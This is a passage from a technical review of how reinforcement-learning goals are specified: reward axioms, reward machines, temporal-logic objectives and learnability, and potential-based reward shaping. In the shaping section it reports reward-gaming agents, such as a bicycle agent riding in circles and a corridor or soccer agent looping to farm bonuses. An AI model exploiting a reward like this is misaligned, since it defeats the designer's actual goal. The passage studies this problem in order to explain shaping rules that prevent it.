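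- **Continuity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Suppose that a taxi's designer puts safety strictly first, and so prefers a quick safe trip to a slow safe trip and a slow safe trip to a crash. Any mixture of the quick trip and the crash with some chance of a crash is worse than the slow trip, and the quick trip for certain is better. There is no break-even point.
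- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. The added step can weaken a preference or wipe it out, but not reverse it. A designer who takes the square root of the total return violates this. Starting from nothing, the designer prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. After a first step that pays 100, the sure total of 105 has a root of about 10.25, while the roots of 111 and 100 average about 10.27, so the designer now prefers the gamble.

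The last axiom compares the strengths of preferences, but Bowling and colleagues state it using preferences alone, without numbers for strength. If u is a utility, X beats Y by the same amount as V beats W when u(X) + u(W) = u(Y) + u(V). This is equivalent to indifference between an even chance of X or W and an even chance of Y or V. Uneven chances can express a ratio other than one between the two differences in utility, and the axiom uses them to express the factor γ.

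Their theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

u(step t, then history h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where the empty history has a utility of 0, and the designer prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The preferences fix the reward up to a positive scale factor. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward and the discounts from preferences that satisfy the axioms.

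The theorem describes exactly which goals a Markov reward can express, under two assumptions. First, the discount may differ from step to step, whereas most training uses a single constant. Second, the preferences cover all histories, including those the environment doesn't allow. A designer whose preferences break an axiom only on impossible histories may therefore still find a reward that works in that environment.

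If a designer's preferences violate only the fifth axiom, adding memory to the state, such as the robot's last direction, can make the reward Markov, because the first four axioms guarantee a reward based on the whole history. For the square root of an undiscounted total, the state has to record the total so far, and each step's reward is the increase in the square root. Memory can't repair a violation of independence, because under any reward, even one based on the whole history, the value of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their values.

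An example that Bowling and colleagues use for the fifth axiom involves both problems. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. The designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The agent must remember the first reward to do this, and Bowling and colleagues say that adding it to the state overcomes the problem.

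This makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the designer's whole ranking. Suppose the chances are even and the designer subtracts twice the variance from the average. Always taking 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 1. Taking the opposite also scores 1, with an average of 1 and no variance. A coin toss between the two policies gives an average of 1.25 and a variance of 0.1875, for a score of 0.875. The designer therefore ranks the coin toss below two equally good policies, and no reward function can produce this ranking. A concave function of the return doesn't cause this problem, so two designers who both call themselves cautious may need different fixes.

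### Weaker and stronger versions of the fifth axiom

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already added single axioms to the four standard ones and worked out how each changes the utility function. The weakest, memorylessness, requires the designer's preferences between possible futures not to depend on what came before. Under the standard axioms, two expected-utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Putting the same step in front of every future can therefore change their utilities only in these two ways. The constant is the step's reward, and the multiplier applies to the utility of everything that follows.

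The multiplier can be greater than 1. Consider a game where one move earns nothing but doubles every later prize, and another earns 3. The doubling move is better if the later prizes add up to 5 (10 against 8) and worse if they add up to 2 (4 against 5). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that even preferences that ignore the past may need a second number at each step. Bowling and colleagues show that their fifth axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ may be any non-negative number.

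A stronger axiom, additivity, removes the multiplier. Under additivity, changing the steps before two futures doesn't change how they compare, even when each future is only one part of a larger lottery. The utility is then a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh don't need a separate discount, because a 10% chance of the task ending at each step has the same effect as γ = 0.9. Under a still stronger axiom, only the starting and final states matter, and the utility is a single function's value at the final state minus its value at the starting state. This axiom suits chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics or diving, where the judges score the whole performance.

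### Seventeen ways to state an objective

If one Markov reward can't state the goal, a designer can choose a richer way of stating it. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared seventeen ways of stating goals in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether, in every finite environment, the first could express every ranking of policies that the second could. The policies could choose actions at random but depended only on the current state.

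The result isn't a ladder from weakest to strongest. Five of the methods can each express a ranking that none of the other four can:

- reward machines, which add a limited memory;
- linear temporal logic, which judges a history by whether a formula about it is true;
- the long-run average reward;
- regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, such as a bonus for randomness;
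- a function applied to the expected return of a Markov reward.

The most important distinction for balancing aims and avoiding risk is whether a function is applied before or after averaging. Suppose a designer wants the agent to reach a goal with a probability of at least one half and doesn't care about further improvement. A function of the expected return can express this by giving the same score to everything above the threshold. Scoring each history and then averaging the scores can't express this, because a method that ranks a 60% chance of success above a 40% chance must also rank 90% above 60%.

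Combining several rewards with any function before averaging can express no more than applying a function to the return of a single reward. The proof uses a single reward that gives every history a different return. The return therefore identifies the history, and the function can assign that history any score. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a computer with finite precision couldn't rely on returns to identify histories this way.

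Even a method that can assign any number to any policy can't always express strict priority of one aim over another. For each level of the first aim, the designer needs a separate interval of numbers to rank policies by the second. Random policies can produce a continuous range of levels, and the number line doesn't have room for that many non-overlapping intervals. If the list of policies is finite, the designer can number them in order.

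The comparison doesn't measure how much harder the more expressive methods are to use. To match an arbitrary function of the visit counts, the multi-objective method may need one reward for every combination of state, action and next state. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, that is 40,000 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive methods in general, and call for research on the trade-off between expressive power and ease of optimisation. Abel and Ho have since tabulated several ways of stating goals by what they can express and whether they allow dynamic programming, which works out long-term values from shorter-term ones. They list constrained and risk-sensitive goals as allowing it and strict priorities as not allowing it.

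### The case for one number and the case against

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) is the best-known defence of using a single number as the reward. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. It would need much the same abilities to maximise its survival time, so the exact reward may not matter much.

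Silver and colleagues support this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every earlier step. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all three while pursuing one goal. Silver and colleagues infer that a general method for maximising reward will also handle special cases, whereas a method designed for a special case usually won't generalise.

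"Reward is enough" presents a hypothesis about which abilities arise from pursuing a reward, and explicitly distinguishes it from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about goals. A goal that no reward can express is therefore not a counterexample to the paper's hypothesis. But the paper also claims that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of aims and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities".

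Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations aren't sufficient. They point to the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Where the front bends inward, no weighting selects the options on it. Policy C is such an option if the agent has to choose among A, B and C without randomizing. They add that a single number can't represent strict priority between aims, and that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so learning from lists is the more general problem.

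They also argue that an agent can adapt to a new goal more easily if it sees each person's reward separately. An agent that sees only an equally weighted sum receives 5 from policy A and 5 from policy B. If the designer later puts all the weight on the first person, that agent can't tell which policy is better. An agent that sees (10, 0) and (0, 10) can work out the new values immediately. Vamplew and colleagues report that some methods already learn about aims that currently carry no weight. This advantage remains even when a weighted sum expresses the present goal perfectly.

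Their biological evidence is less decisive. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, social contact and sex, and they use several signals just to regulate salt intake. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that a single signal couldn't combine such aims, but a reward that depends on the animal's condition could give pain more weight now and hunger more weight later. So although animals receive many signals, a single number might still sum up the trade-offs between them.

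Each side is partly right about whether a single reward can state the goal. Silver and colleagues define an environment as something that may respond to the entire history, so a reward can depend on more than what the agent currently sees. Such a reward can express a concave function of the return, so their claim about risk-averse utilities holds for designers who maximise expected utility. But a single reward can't express variance penalties, strict priorities or minimum standards for expected returns, and Vamplew and colleagues are right that those goals need more than one number. The designer also has to supply a rule for combining the list of rewards, and if that rule is a weighted sum, the list can state only what a single reward could.

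Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar rewards would be undesirable even if they were sufficient to produce artificial general intelligence, because they make unsafe or unethical behaviour much more likely. A proof that some reward expresses the right goal wouldn't answer this objection, because the designer would still have to find that reward.

### Goals to respect or mistakes to correct

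Subramani and colleagues ask whether goals that break the standard axioms are reasonable. They consider the case where only finitely many histories are possible and the designer judges policies only by the histories they might produce. In that case, any ranking of policies that can't be expressed by scoring each history must break independence or continuity. If rationality requires both axioms, designers gain little from methods that go beyond such scores.

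Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence with a hidden coin toss. Suppose someone has tossed a coin but nobody has seen the result. If it landed heads, the outcome is the same whatever the designer picks, and if it landed tails, the designer gets the option picked in advance. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so the designer should pick whatever would be better in that case.

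In the two-person version of the story, heads means policy B, and tails means the designer chooses between A and C. Before the flip, the designer plans to choose A, which gives expected returns of (5, 5). But if the coin lands tails, the choice is between (10, 0) from A and (4, 4) from C, and the designer now prefers C. A designer who is free to switch will do so, which changes the plan's expected returns to (2, 7), a worse result by the designer's own standard. An agent built to pursue this goal therefore has to stick to its original plan to avoid the worse result.

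The designer can reply that the toss gave both people a fair chance, so A after a lost toss isn't the same outcome as A chosen outright. The history should then record the toss, and the preference may satisfy independence. But this reply has the same weakness as putting everything into the robot's state, because the axioms rule nothing out if a designer may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference seems to break one.

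Strict priority is harder to defend as an actual goal. Almost every taxi trip carries some risk of a crash, so a taxi that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage, however urgent the journey. Most people who say safety comes first probably mean it has a very large weight, which a single reward can express. A minimum standard, such as a regulator's limit on expected accidents, is different because the taxi's designer has no authority to trade accidents against fares. The limit violates independence, but the designer should still respect it.

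Completeness may also be too strong an assumption. Abel and Ho mention work in philosophy and economics that rejects it, and they treat the choice of axioms for goals as open. An agent that can't compare two outcomes must still act, though, and a reward would make it act as if the comparison had been settled.

Psychologists have documented many departures from the standard axioms in human behaviour, but Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goal is different from how they behave while pursuing it. Someone who picks the more expensive of two loans may still have a consistent wish to pay less. Given this distinction, inconsistent choices don't refute the theorem. But designers who infer a goal from people's choices still have to decide which inconsistencies belong to the goal and which are errors, and fitting a single reward treats them all as errors.

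The fifth axiom needs no such defence, because breaking it isn't irrational. Someone who has just received 100 can sensibly accept a gamble that they would have refused before receiving it. An agent serving this person needs to track the running total, but its designer has no reason to change the goal.

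## Tasks about order and about forever: more can be stated, less can be learned

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show that a robot's position alone can't determine its reward. The robot moves around an office floor of twelve by nine squares. It earns 1 for completing its task, which is to visit the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 for everything else. The same step into the office therefore earns 1 if the robot has already been to the coffee machine and 0 if it hasn't.

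The robot's position doesn't determine the best action either. In one successful run, the robot starts one square to the right of the coffee machine, steps left to it, steps back, and then goes down twice to reach the office. It stands on its starting square twice, and it has to go left the first time and down the second.

### Building a reward machine

As with the robot that must never turn, the remedy is to add memory to the state. A reward machine is a small automaton that records progress through a task. A designer can build one for the coffee task in four steps:

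1. List the events that matter, which are reaching the coffee machine and reaching the office. A labelling function reports when either one happens.
2. Give the machine a state for each stage of the task: "no coffee", "has coffee" and "done". A task with irreversible mistakes also needs a "failed" state.
3. Write the transitions. Reaching the coffee machine changes "no coffee" to "has coffee", and reaching the office changes "has coffee" to "done". Anything else leaves the stage as it is.
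4. Attach a reward of 1 to the change from "has coffee" to "done", and 0 to everything else.

In the run above, the stage changes to "has coffee" after the first step, stays there for two steps, and changes to "done" on the fourth, which earns the reward of 1.

The learner's state is now a pair, the robot's square and the machine's stage. The floor has 108 squares and the task has two unfinished stages, which makes 216 states, plus the finished ones. The reward

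R((square, stage), step, (new square, new stage)) = 1 if the stage changes from "has coffee" to "done", and 0 otherwise

is Markov in these pairs, so ordinary methods such as Q-learning can use it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this construction gives every policy the value it had under the original machine. It also doesn't require anyone to know the environment's transition probabilities, the chances with which each action leads to each next state.

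### How well agents learn with reward machines

A learner that has access to the machine can learn more from each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes a form of Q-learning that keeps a separate table of action values for each stage and updates every table after every step. When the robot enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing. Under the machine's rules, the same step would have earned 1 with coffee, so the algorithm updates the "has coffee" table too. The robot can therefore learn the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee machine.

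Ordinary reward machines need someone to write a labelling function for each environment. Krug and Neider's symbolic machines instead attach conditions to the raw state, such as a range of coordinates. In one test, a robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three parts. Q-learning on position alone did poorly. So did a neural network given the last 100 positions, although Krug and Neider say this history should have covered all the necessary steps. On a grid, learners with a machine reached the best possible score, and the symbolic and ordinary machines gave identical results. With continuous coordinates, neural-network learners with machines did well but fell short of the best score. The symbolic machines therefore save labour without changing how well the agent learns. The failure of the 100-position network suggests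 that a compact memory can be easier to learn from than a long record containing the same information.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (a shorter version appeared in 2022) deals with rewards that vary by chance. In its mining task, an agent has to find equipment, then find ore, and then take the ore to market. Purity and prices fluctuate, so the same delivery can earn different amounts. An ordinary reward machine attaches a fixed number to each transition, such as 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, while a stochastic one attaches a probability distribution.

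The distributions describe the rewards more fully, but they don't let a designer specify any new behaviour. The paper proves that two machines with the same average rewards after every sequence of events have the same optimal policy, so a designer who knows the averages can use them in an ordinary machine. The distributions help when the agent has to infer the machine from experience. An inference method for ordinary machines kept adding stages to account for the noise and ran out of time on both noisy test tasks. The stochastic method learned an optimal policy on both, though it requires knowing in advance how widely the rewards can vary. Without noise, all the methods did equally well.

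Faulty sensors cause a related problem, since a false report of coffee puts the machine in the wrong stage. Parac and colleagues' method infers a machine from unreliable reports and keeps a probability for each stage instead of assuming the machine is in a particular one. Their agents did about as well as those with handcrafted machines and better than those with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn its own summary of the past.

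### Eventually and never

The coffee task ends when the robot reaches the office with coffee. Other tasks set no deadline, or last forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing infinite runs, which computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave as specified. Two of its formulas are

- F goal: the robot eventually reaches the goal.
- G ¬danger: the robot never enters the danger zone. (G means "always" and ¬ means "not".)

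Each infinite run makes a formula true or false. The value of a policy is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

F goal needs only one bit of memory, for whether the robot has reached the goal, and G ¬danger needs only one, for whether it has entered the danger zone. The difficulty is that no finite part of a run can show that F goal is false or that G ¬danger is true, because the robot might still reach the goal or enter the danger zone later.

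### Turning the formulas into rewards

The obvious reward for F goal is 1 on reaching the goal, but discounting can make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot can either try a jump that takes it to the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys it, or wait at a door that has a 1% chance of opening at each step and leads straight to the goal. Waiting is better for F goal because the door will eventually open with probability 1. But waiting has an expected return of only 0.01 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.09, while the jump has 0.9.

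Raising γ to 0.999 solves this case, since waiting then returns about 0.91. But if the door's chance of opening is one in 10,000, waiting returns about 0.09 again. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even if it depends on the whole history. They construct a set of states and actions where, for any such reward, there are transition probabilities under which an optimal policy is less likely to reach the goal than another policy. Some translations from LTL to discounted rewards work when γ is high enough, but how high depends on probabilities the learner doesn't know.

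Averaging the rewards over the whole infinite run removes the problem. For F goal, a two-state machine gives a reward of 0 at every step until the robot reaches the goal and 1 afterwards. The long-run average is 1 if the robot ever arrives, however long it takes, and 0 if it doesn't, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of success. For G ¬danger, the machine gives a reward of 1 until the robot enters the danger zone and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues show that these machines work in every environment.

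They also prove that this approach has a limit. If a robot must keep returning to a charging station forever, a policy that returns once every thousand steps does the task perfectly, but a reward of 1 per visit gives it an average of only 0.001. A risky policy with a 90% chance of staying at the station forever and a 10% chance of never reaching it averages 0.9. No averaging machine that receives only the labels, such as "at the station", avoids this problem in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates LTL and a broader family called ω-regular objectives into averaged rewards while preserving the optimal policies. Its machines can also read the environment's states and actions. The paper also proves that without a machine to provide memory, an averaged reward can't express some of these tasks, even when the designer knows every transition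 probability.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

An averaging machine can therefore state F goal exactly. Whether an agent can learn the task is a separate question, which Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They use a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a margin ε and a failure probability δ. After N sampled steps, the learner must output a policy such that

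Probability(value of the learned policy ≥ best possible value − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The number N may depend on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. The same N must therefore work in every environment of a given size. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow no faster than a polynomial.

They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is enough to determine, for every run, whether the formula is true. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but F goal and G ¬danger aren't.

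The proof uses two environments that are almost certain to look alike for any fixed number of steps. In both, the agent starts in a waiting room with two buttons and presses one at each step. The press does nothing with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, in the first environment, button 1 leads to the goal and button 2 leads to a trap. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. The agent can't leave the goal or the trap. Always pressing the correct button reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is.

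Until the agent first leaves the waiting room, its observations are the same in both environments, so it has to guess which one it is in. Whatever succeeds in one environment fails in the other, which means that any policy's probabilities of reaching the goal in the two environments add up to 1. Every policy therefore falls short of the best value by at least one half in at least one environment. So a learner that has seen no exit fails at least half the time in at least one of them.

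The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. The overall failure probability in that environment is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N, and keeping it down to δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this gives at least 161 samples when p is 1% and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. No N is large enough for every p. The bound applies even to a learner that can sample any action in any state, so better exploration can't lower it.

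The same pair of environments works for "never enter the trap", because the agent eventually leaves the waiting room and can then avoid the trap only by reaching the goal. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other formula that isn't finitary. Each has a run in which, no matter how late, a different continuation could still change whether the formula is satisfied, and they build a similar pair of environments around that run. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "never" tasks.

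Yang and colleagues also tested existing LTL learning algorithms. In the two-button example, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-best policy. The number rose sharply as p fell, and they found similar results with other algorithms and tasks.

### Why discounted reward is learnable

Discounted reward has a PAC guarantee because distant events barely affect it. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps can change the return by at most 0.01.

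In the two-button example, a learner can meet this guarantee with a policy that is certain to end in the trap. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and p is 0.001. The right button then has a value of just under 0.01 and the wrong one has a value of 0, so both are acceptable if the margin ε is 0.01. When p is too small for the learner to tell the buttons apart, discounting has also made the difference between their values smaller than ε.

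Discounted values also change little when the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, but the values of tasks about forever can change completely. If standing still carries no risk, a robot that stands still forever satisfies G ¬danger with probability 1. If each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the danger zone, that probability is 0. Alur and colleagues use this sensitivity to prove that no step-by-step translation of "never" tasks into discounted rewards is robust, even if it adds memory to the state. In a robust translation, any policy close enough to the best under the reward is also close to the best at the task.

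### Ways around the theorem

The guarantee covers the worst case, and a particular environment may be much easier. If p is 0.1, an agent pressing either button will leave the waiting room after ten steps on average. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and others that has a PAC guarantee if the user supplies the smallest transition probability in the environment. Another, by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu, requires knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. This knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the samples, since a finite sample can't rule out a rarer transition. A third option is to have the learner report the margin it can guarantee, but that margin may be so wide that the guarantee is meaningless.

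A designer can also change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if it is continuous, meaning that for any margin ε there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get scores within ε of each other. F goal fails this test because, for any H, two runs can share their first H steps and then one can reach the goal and score 1 while the other never reaches it and scores 0. If a computer can calculate the score to any accuracy, the objective is continuous and the computer can also find H.

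The proof turns the objective into a task of H steps. The learner's state becomes the entire history, and its only reward comes at step H, where it receives an approximate score for the run. An existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks can then solve it. This construction can be very inefficient because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with H. The 2023 definition of learnability therefore requires N to be finite but drops the polynomial limit. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, although Yang and colleagues know of no practical objective that is learnable without it.

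Discounted reward machines pass the test, so the coffee task is learnable. In 2017, Littman and others proposed a variant of LTL that is also learnable. Its "eventually" and "always" have a fixed chance of expiring at each step, so F goal becomes "reach the goal before the timer runs out". With a 1% chance of expiry per step, the first 459 steps determine the score to within 0.01. But a robot that needs a million steps to reach the goal will almost always run out of time.

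The discounted objectives translated from LTL are also learnable once the designer fixes the discount factors. These are hard to choose because the values that make the objective's best policy also best for F goal depend on the unknown transition probabilities. The designer therefore has a learning guarantee for the discounted objective, but doesn't know whether the chosen factors are right for F goal in that environment.

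### The trade-off between expressing and teaching

The theorem shows that no fixed number of samples is enough to learn F goal or G ¬danger in every environment of a given size. For any learner and any number of samples N, there is an environment where the learner fails with probability close to one half or higher. Changing the training reward can't remove this limit, because the samples may not contain the information the learner needs. The averaging machine for F goal has the same limit, because a policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the goal. A PAC guarantee for one would therefore also be a guarantee for the other.

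Because F goal is not learnable, no reward can have both a PAC guarantee and, for every ε, a fixed margin that works in every environment. A margin works if any policy whose reward is within that margin of the best is also within ε of the best for F goal. A designer can still have both in a restricted class of environments, such as those where every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%.

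A discounted reward machine can express the coffee task, which no Markov reward on position can, and it keeps the PAC guarantee. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a more expressive reward is always harder to learn from. The guarantee is lost only when the verdict on a run can depend on events arbitrarily far in the future. Even with the guarantee, learning the coffee task may be slow, because the robot gets no reward until it finishes.

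## Reaching a goal across lava: rewards with the same best policy that teach differently

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and earns 1 if all 20 are correct and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every attempt earns the average reward of 0, so policy-gradient updates don't change the policy. An update that used exact averages instead of samples would raise the policy's preference for each correct choice by only about one two-millionth of the learning rate.

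No algorithm can learn quickly from this reward in every environment of this kind. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that, in at least one such environment, any given algorithm must try about half of all the action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. With 20 binary choices, that takes about 10.5 million steps.

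### The bicycle that rode in circles

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding bonuses for progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus whenever it headed toward the goal.

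Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short corridor. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and future rewards are not discounted. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Each back-and-forth pair then earns 1, so an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it forever. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example in which a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

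### Bonuses that cancel out

The corridor's reward is easy to fix by making the penalty for a step back equal to the bonus for a step forward. If both are 3, each back-and-forth pair of steps gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

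F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential function, however misleading.

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Consider a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The first step adds γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step's bonus is γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and discounting multiplies it by γ, so it adds γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁). The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, which leaves

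shaped return = original return + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a run that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term with Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero. The other term, Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's value from that state falls by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. If the original reward expresses an ordering of policies, the shaped reward expresses the same one.

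As a small example of this cancellation, suppose an agent stands three steps from a goal, γ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Walking straight there earns bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which total 3 after discounting. If the agent first steps back and then walks to the goal, its bonuses are −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which also total 3 after discounting. The detour doesn't change the total, but the agent gets a negative bonus as soon as it steps the wrong way.

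Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a bonus can give different totals to two routes that begin and end in the same places, and if the original reward barely separates the routes, the bonus will determine which is better. In a particular environment the bonus may do no harm, and a designer who knows the environment can check this. The chess program's queen bonus, for example, changed the best move at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.9. Potential-based shaping needs no such check because its guarantee holds "under arbitrary transition dynamics", as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave put it in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022).

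### What happens at the end of an episode

When a training run stops, as most do, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) doesn't vanish. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first exit and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent should take the second exit, but the shaped reward is higher for the first whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1.

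Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if a time limit cuts it short. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Cancelling only the final bonus, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, isn't enough, because the states just before the exits could have equally lopsided potentials. Time limits are common because computing power is limited, and Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that these limits introduce a bias into shaped rewards.

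This rule would have fixed the queen bonus. If every position in which the program is a queen up has a potential of 3, and every other position, including all finished games, has a potential of 0, capturing the queen in the middle of a game earns 3γ. Capturing it with a move that stalemates the opponent ends the game and earns nothing, so the quiet move that forces checkmate is better at any discount factor above zero.

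The rule has an awkward side effect when potentials are negative during the episode and zero at the end, because every ending then earns a bonus, including the bad ones. *Reward Machines* (2020) shows this with a version of the coffee task in which breaking a decoration ends the episode. An automatic procedure for choosing potentials gave the agent 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it had coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards. The best policy still avoids the decorations, since the bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total however it ends, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet.

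### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the bonus does to Q-learning. Take two Q-learners. One starts with all its estimates of action values at 0 and receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its estimates for each state start at Φ(s). When both take the same first step, the first learner's error is

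r + [γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ·0 − 0

and the second learner's error is

r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

These are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. By induction, the same is true of every later step, and the second learner's estimates always exceed the first's by exactly Φ(s). Common ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates within a state, and adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't change those differences. The two learners therefore behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of estimates should fill it in with the potential at the start and leave out the bonus.

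The equivalence also explains how shaping can greatly slow learning without changing which policy is best. A potential that is too low has the same effect as initial estimates that are too low. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, finding the goal for the first time can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the number grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to others.

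The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives each state the return that the best policy earns from there. With this potential, the best policy's shaped value is 0 in every state and any action that isn't optimal has a negative shaped value, so the agent never has to look more than one step ahead. In the task with 20 choices and no discounting, the optimal value is 1 until the first mistake and 0 afterward. A correct choice therefore earns 0, and the first wrong one immediately earns −1. An agent that never repeats a punished choice needs at most 21 attempts instead of about a million.

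In practice the potential is a guess, because a designer who knew the optimal value function wouldn't need to train anything. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent crossed a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent would get about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. According to Klassen's slides, they also tested half this potential.

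AI models can now supply the guess. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show pairs of images from a robot's surroundings to a small model that handles images and text, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They fit a scoring model to the answers, much as developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, but use the score as a potential instead of a reward. Wrong answers can then slow learning but can't change the best policy, so the method can use smaller, cheaper models. They report faster learning in two sets of robot tasks. Their potentials lie between 0 and 0.9, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward for reaching it is positive even after the potential drops to zero.

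Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's estimates of progress in the same way. They checked the guarantee in an environment with three states, and the best policy stayed the same even with deliberately misleading potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward. They leave for later experiments the separate question of whether the agent learns the right policy faster.

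### 160 runs across walls and lava

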